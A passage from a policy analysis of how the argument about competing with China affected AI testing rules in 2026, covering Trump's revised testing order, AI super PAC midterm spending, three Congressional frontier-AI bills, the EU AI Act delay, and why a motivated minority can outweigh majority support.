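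Trump signed a new version on June 2, without a ceremony. The government would now have up to 30 days to examine a model before release, and participation was still voluntary. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a White House statement that the government was not overseeing all new models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Anthropic used competitiveness as a reason to support the tests, praising the order as a step toward "strengthening America's leadership in AI". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the order but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily torn down in its first year.

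The China argument delayed the order by 12 days and probably shortened the tests by 60 days, but it didn't remove them. The danger that had prompted the order was still there, and more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The White House had also reportedly blocked Anthropic, on security grounds, from giving Mythos to more companies. Officials who accepted the argument about the race in general were evidently willing to slow an American company when the risk was specific enough.

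### Did the China argument win votes in the midterms?

The November 2026 midterms might have shown whether the argument works on voters, because its supporters had plenty of money to spend. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The total includes spending by both Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, and Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has large donations from Anthropic.

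But the advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Public First's groups did much the same. Results in those races can't show whether voters care about falling behind China, because that argument wasn't in the ads.

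Leading the Future's choice of subject is a small piece of evidence that the China argument did not reliably win votes. Campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, and the group would have had every reason to use the argument if it had worked. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. But the groups mainly wanted to elect friendly candidates, so they could use whatever message worked best in each district. An argument could persuade people about a testing rule without swaying their choice between two candidates.

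The results are no easier to read:

| Race or group of races | What happened | Why it doesn't test the argument |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Alex Bores lost after Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him | Public First spent about $15 million for him, and the winner also campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future | The Democrat attacked her over data centers |
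| Republicans backed by either network | Most lost | Candidates with money from the pro-safety side lost too, so the swing to the Democrats is a likelier cause |
| Leading the Future's other general election spending | Went mostly to safe seats | The candidates would probably have won anyway |

The sums were also small for that year. The AI groups' $79 million was equal to about 0.7% of spending on political advertising, which passed $11 billion.

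Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic candidates ran ads against technology companies, compared with just two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, treats the number as proof that the message works, since campaigns test their ads so carefully. The number does show that Democratic strategists believed the message works, but most of the ads were about the cost of living, data centers or corruption. Support for those messages doesn't translate directly into support for testing AI models.

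A super PAC could run a better test with the same money. It could choose 60 media markets, show an ad about China and an AI bill in a random half of them, and then poll people in all 60 about the bill.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

In September 2026 Trump was still dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity as a hoax, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he had softened his position, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

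The competitiveness argument thus changed from a reason to refuse a voluntary test in May to a limit on how burdensome rules could be in November, which leaves room for light ones. But Trump didn't hold to the new position consistently. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

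Talks with China could weaken the argument further, because rules that bind both countries give neither an advantage. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. Until both governments sign a written agreement, opponents of an American rule can still say that China won't follow it.

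Some industry leaders had meanwhile changed sides. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Musk backed the call, although Altman had told Cruz 16 months earlier that prior approval would be disastrous and Musk had lobbied against the testing order in May. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is much more vulnerable to the China argument than the paperwork in SB 53 because it would delay development.

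Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Supporters of safety rules often say that the competitiveness argument also serves the companies that make it. Both sides have apparently concluded that voters and politicians distrust AI companies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

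| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, Democrat) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Requires approval before companies release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

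None of the three bills is law. Cruz and Scalise wanted to override stronger state laws in 2025, but none of these bills would do so. The MONITOR Act would create a system of prior approval, which Schatz said in May 2025 that nobody wanted. The China argument will probably work best against that bill and against the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, since both could delay American companies for months.

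### The same argument in Europe

European politicians have also used the argument, naming the United States as a rival alongside China. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, was due to impose duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of these duties until as late as December 2027. It wanted to make European companies more competitive, and large companies had asked for a pause.

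The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. It might have delayed the duties even if it had thought competitiveness irrelevant. Still, the case shows that the competitiveness argument can work against a rule that is already law, and can work without invoking China. Cruz cited Europe as a warning of what happens to countries that regulate, and European officials drew a similar lesson from their own position.

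### How an argument can win without the public

No federal law requires government testing of AI before release, although most Americans, including a majority of Republicans, tell pollsters that they want AI companies to meet safety requirements. The day after Trump canceled the order, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favored such testing. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that found support in both parties for testing and for a federal AI agency.

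Part of the explanation is that few people vote on the issue. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Suppose 80% of voters support a testing rule and 20% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 10% of the opponents. A politician who opposes the rule loses

0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6% of voters,

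while one who supports it loses

0.20 × 0.10 = 2.0%.

The politician does better by siding with the minority. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. If safety became a major issue and 5% of the rule's supporters voted on it, opposing the rule would lose the politician 4% of voters, and siding with the majority would become the better choice.

Lobbying matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. The ban on state rules was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta and had the support of Sacks and another White House adviser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), yet it lost almost unanimously. Lobbyists needed at least half the Senate to keep the ban in the bill, while governors, attorneys general and parents were all lobbying against them. The difference in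 May 2026 was that they had to persuade only one man to stop the testing order, and he already believed that winning the race mattered more than almost anything else.

Supporters of the argument also needed the president only to do nothing. Stopping a new policy is easier than passing one, whatever the argument, and the American system gives opponents many chances to block it. That may explain some of the argument's record, since it failed to get a ban on state laws through Congress but succeeded when supporters needed a president not to sign something. The December 2025 order against state laws fits this explanation less well because the argument helped justify a new policy, though again only one person had to agree.

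The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which should make it easier to pass a safety bill. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. A bill supported by most voters, most representatives and 66 senators could therefore fail because the president thought it would help China.
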